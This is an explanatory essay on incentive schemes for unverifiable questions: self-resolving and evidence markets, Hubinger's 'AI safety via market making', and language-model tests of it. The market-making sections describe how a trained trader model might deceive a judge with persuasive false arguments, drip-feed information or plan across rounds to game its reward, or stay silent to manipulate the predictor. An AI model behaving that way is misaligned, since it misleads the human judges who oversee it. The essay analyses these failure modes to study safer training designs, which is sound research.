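*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market in which forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what she knows and states a probability. After every forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last forecast takes the place of the outcome, because the person who made it could see all the others. Each forecaster earns the average profit that her change to the forecast would bring in a logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) market if the last forecast were the true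 probability.

Suppose the forecast probability of a serious flaw in the safety argument is 10% and she raises it to 15%. With b at $1,000, she gets $12 if the last forecast is also 15% and loses $11 if it is back at 10%. So the reward for a correction that later forecasters confirm still shrinks with the square of the error.

A person who forecasts near the end could mislead the last forecaster, or push her towards an extreme answer, since the rule pays more for confident agreement. The last few people therefore get a flat fee instead of a score. Each earlier forecaster is followed by enough people for their independent knowledge to outweigh her influence. The number needed depends on how much each person knows. Suppose the sponsor wants the tester to expect the last forecast to be within one percentage point of her honest estimate. By the paper's formula, 21 later forecasters are enough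 if each has a clue that is right 80% of the time. If the clues are right 60% of the time, it takes 149, which is probably more people than are qualified to judge a specialised safety argument.

The flat fees also reduce the expected reward for a correction. To score 20 people on average and pay another 21 a flat fee, the sponsor ends the market with probability 1/41 after each forecast. The tester then has about a 60% chance of being scored, so her five-point correction is worth about $7. To cover her $200 cost, b would have to be about $27,500, compared with $16,350 in a market that an event resolves.

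If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it and everyone scores zero. This removes peer prediction's reward for agreeing on the obvious answer, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to read the argument. The proof that honesty is a stable outcome assumes that people already have their private knowledge, and Srinivasan and colleagues leave the effort of acquiring it for future work. At low stakes, that omission could make the scheme fail. Suppose the people who come after the tester decide that a few dollars isn't worth two hours of reading, and copy her number. She could say 99% and collect about $2,200 when the last forecast agreed with hers.

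The sponsor could prevent this by placing trusted experts at the end of the line, an option the paper suggests. But 21 experts who each spend $200 worth of time would cost $4,200 per question, and a sponsor who can find them might ask them the question directly.

Srinivasan and colleagues say that their design still needs empirical tests, and describe the results for earlier peer-based schemes as mixed. A 2024 review, *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, classes the design as a sequential form of peer prediction. It is more sceptical of ordinary markets that pay out on their own final price, which it describes as bubbles with nothing underlying them. The organisers of one replication market paid out this way because the replications were taking too long, and the market turned out to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. That isn't evidence for the method, because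 the traders had believed they were betting on the replications.

### Paying for evidence as well as opinions

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, let traders submit evidence along with a forecast, or without one. The market starts as an LMSR, but b falls as good evidence accumulates. A trader's expected pay has two parts:

b × (the usual reward for improving the forecast) + (the fall in b) × H

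H measures how uncertain she still is about the result. It is 0.69 for a probability of 50%, 0.42 for 15% and 0.06 for 1%.

Suppose the tester raises a forecast from 10% to 15% and submits evidence good enough to lower b from $1,000 to $900. She can expect $12 for the forecast and $42 for the evidence. The payment for evidence doesn't depend on the size of the error, so she would earn something even if her evidence confirmed the existing price. She could also leave the forecast at 10% and submit only the evidence, without risking a loss.

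The evidence payments come out of the same fund as everything else, which limits what the sponsor can lose but also reduces what later corrections earn. The tester's evidence would have to reduce b by about $444 to cover her $200 cost. The next person to make a five-point correction would then earn $7 instead of $12.

When no event can settle a question, the market settles it using evidence that traders submit. In the paper's main example, the question is which AI model is better at some task, and the evidence is test questions with answers. Once a set number of test questions has arrived, the market picks a winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them correctly. The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by holding back questions that hurt her side.

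Randomness in the draw also makes knowledge less valuable. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions and the other answers 60, and one trader supplied ten of the questions. If the draw is random enough that she could shift the odds by at most five points by withholding hers, the better model wins only 55% of the time. A trader who knew exactly how both models would score could then earn about $5 by moving the price from 50% to 55%. With a less random draw, the better model wins 88% of the time, but the guaranteed limit on how far withholding the ten questions could shift the odds rises to 50 points. Hossain and colleagues reply that a sponsor can ignore the draw and count the evidence directly, if traders submit all of it.

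Somebody still has to check that the evidence is relevant, correct and new. Peer prediction would work badly because the checkers may also be traders. Checkers who already hold contracts would approve only evidence that helps them, and those who plan to trade later would reject everything, to keep b high. The paper instead gives the job to a language model and charges the computing cost to traders through fees. Anyone who thinks the model is wrong can put up a stake and write a counter-argument. If the model then changes its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise, the challenger loses the stake.

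If the stake were $100 and the reward $20, a challenger would have to be more than 83% sure of winning, even if writing the counter-argument took no time. If it took the tester an hour, she would challenge only if she also held contracts that the decision affected, so mistakes that hurt nobody's position would tend to go uncorrected.

Hossain and colleagues prove their results mathematically and report no experiments. They assume that evidence is free to acquire, and say that much work remains before the checking could withstand adversaries in a real-money market.

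### Predicting what a judge will think

A market can also pay out on a named person's final opinion. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, turned this idea into a way of training AI models to answer questions whose answers people can't easily check. One model, the predictor, acts as the market maker. A second, the trader, tries to prove it wrong. For a yes-or-no question such as whether the safety argument is sound, training works as follows:

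1. The predictor estimates the probability that a human judge will say "yes" at the end of the process.
2. The trader writes an argument intended to move that estimate as far as possible.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The two models repeat this until the estimate stops changing.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final opinion.

Training rewards the predictor for coming close to the judge's final opinion and the trader for the size of each shift it causes. Afterwards, the developers keep the predictor and discard the trader. If the method works, the predictor can immediately forecast what the judge would think after hearing every relevant argument.

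A correction earns a reward here only if it changes the predicted opinion. If the judge would never understand the flaw in step four of the safety argument, the trader gains nothing by pointing it out. False arguments can also be more convincing than true ones, as Hubinger acknowledges. As a partial remedy, he proposes letting the trader question a saved copy of itself from when it made an earlier claim, so that it can earn a reward by exposing its own lie.

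The trader must also care only about its reward in the current round. Otherwise it could release information in small pieces, or earn one reward for pushing the estimate from 10% to 50% with a misleading argument and a second for rebutting that argument. Hubinger would use the predictor, with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, to check that neither model plans ahead.

A critic of the proposal doubted that training would settle on the truth. If the predictor is right from the start, no argument moves it and the trader earns nothing, so the trader might do better by sometimes keeping quiet to stop the predictor from learning exactly what to expect. Hubinger answered that the trader he has in mind would take the predictor's estimate as given and wouldn't choose its habits for their effect on the predictor. The critic thought training might not produce such a trader.

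### What replaces money when models are in training

The reward in this scheme is a number that the training program uses to adjust a model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model has no savings to risk or consulting work to give up, and it can't stay out, so it has no entry threshold like the tester's $200. The developers bear the costs, mainly computing and the judge's time.

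The squared-error result doesn't apply to the trader. In Hubinger's comparison, the trader has a small, fixed budget and can change the probability of an event after betting on it. If she buys at 10 cents and raises the probability to 15%, she makes 50% on average, and if she raises it to 20%, she makes 100%. Doubling the shift doubles her reward, whereas under the LMSR the reward would roughly quadruple.

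The result also applies to a predictor trained on a logarithmic or Brier score, but there no fixed cost prevents training from correcting small errors. A predictor that says 10% when it should say 15% loses very little score, yet training can correct it as long as the adjustments are distinguishable from chance. If the judge answers only "yes" or "no", it takes about 730 questions before the average improvement from fixing this error is twice its standard error. An error of 40 points takes about 19 questions. At half an hour per question and $100 an hour, the judge's time would cost $36,500 for the smaller error and $950 for the larger one. Both figures would be lower if the judge stated a probability, because the predictor would have more to learn from.

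### Tests with language models

Early tests left out the rewards. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes (2024) showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but had not yet built the training steps and did not evaluate whether the method worked.

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a larger experiment, also without training. The same model played both market maker and trader. The market maker gave a claim, its reasoning and a probability, and the trader wrote one sentence meant to move that probability as far as possible without making anything up. They repeated this until the last three probabilities were within 20 points of each other, up to a limit of ten judgements. The table shows the gain in accuracy from the first judgement to the final one, in percentage points, averaged over the models in each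 family.

| Type of question | GPT | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Basic moral intuitions | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Fairness | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results for individual models varied much more. One mid-sized Qwen model gained 20 points on fairness, while a GPT model with 20 billion parameters did worse on four of the five types. Mid-sized models usually gained the most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models couldn't use the arguments well and the largest had less room to improve. Having less room to improve might also limit the gains for today's much stronger models. They report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate, in which two models argue opposite sides, although debate sometimes produced a larger gain over its own starting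 point.

These results show that a model often answers better after reading objections to its first answer. They are weak evidence about incentives, because the trader followed an instruction and earned nothing for moving the estimate. The comparison was with the model's first answer, so some of the gain might have come from extra chances to reconsider. The stopping rule is also too loose to remove small errors. A market maker that went from 45% to 55% to 60% would stop there, although its estimate had just crossed 50%.

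All the questions had known answers, which made accuracy measurable but left out the cases where people need such a method. Gho and colleagues also assumed good faith and did not test a trader that tries to deceive.

### Rewarding the person who adds the missing context

A judge who pays for information according to how useful it seems may pay more for a misleading claim than for the same claim with its context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer thinks an event is 10% likely. A persuasive claim raises her estimate to 40%, but the claim with its context would raise it only to 20%. If she pays under the logarithmic rule, with b at $1,000, for the improvement she thinks she has received, the seller earns about $311 for the claim alone and $44 for the claim with its context. A seller who knows both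 will therefore leave out the context.

Their remedy is to let other people sell information about the information. An AI agent inspects the offers for the buyer, because she can't judge a fact herself without learning it for free. Before buying, the agent can get advice from the market on which offers to trust, then advice on that advice, up to a fixed depth. The agent has to remember everything it buys. Otherwise it might learn that boiling makes a poisonous bean safe, use this only to decide which warnings to buy, and still refuse the boiled bean. The buyer pays for each piece of advice, so she bears the cost of checking.

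For training AI models, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh generalise Hubinger's method beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of a model contribute information in turn, and after each contribution the human evaluator notes what she would now decide. At the end, she uses everything she has heard to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision, and subtracts its cost. In the example, the copy that made the persuasive claim would lose $47, because 40% was a worse estimate than 10% if the right figure is 20%. The copy that supplied the context would earn $92, before costs.

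In equilibrium, the first copy outputs something that no later copy can profitably add to, so the later copies output nothing and earn nothing. Developers can still keep running them, so the threat of correction remains. People who earned nothing by checking would eventually leave, as bounty hunters do when flaws become rare.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for the market but haven't trained a model with the reward. They also give an example in which the reward fails. The right choice is worth 1 unit more than the wrong one. A true claim points to the right choice, but an easily made objection seems to refute it, and answering that objection costs 100 units. No copy will spend 100 units to gain 1, so the first copy never makes the true claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the resulting loss cannot exceed the cost of defending the truth, but even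 that guarantee would allow large errors when a sound argument takes many units to defend.
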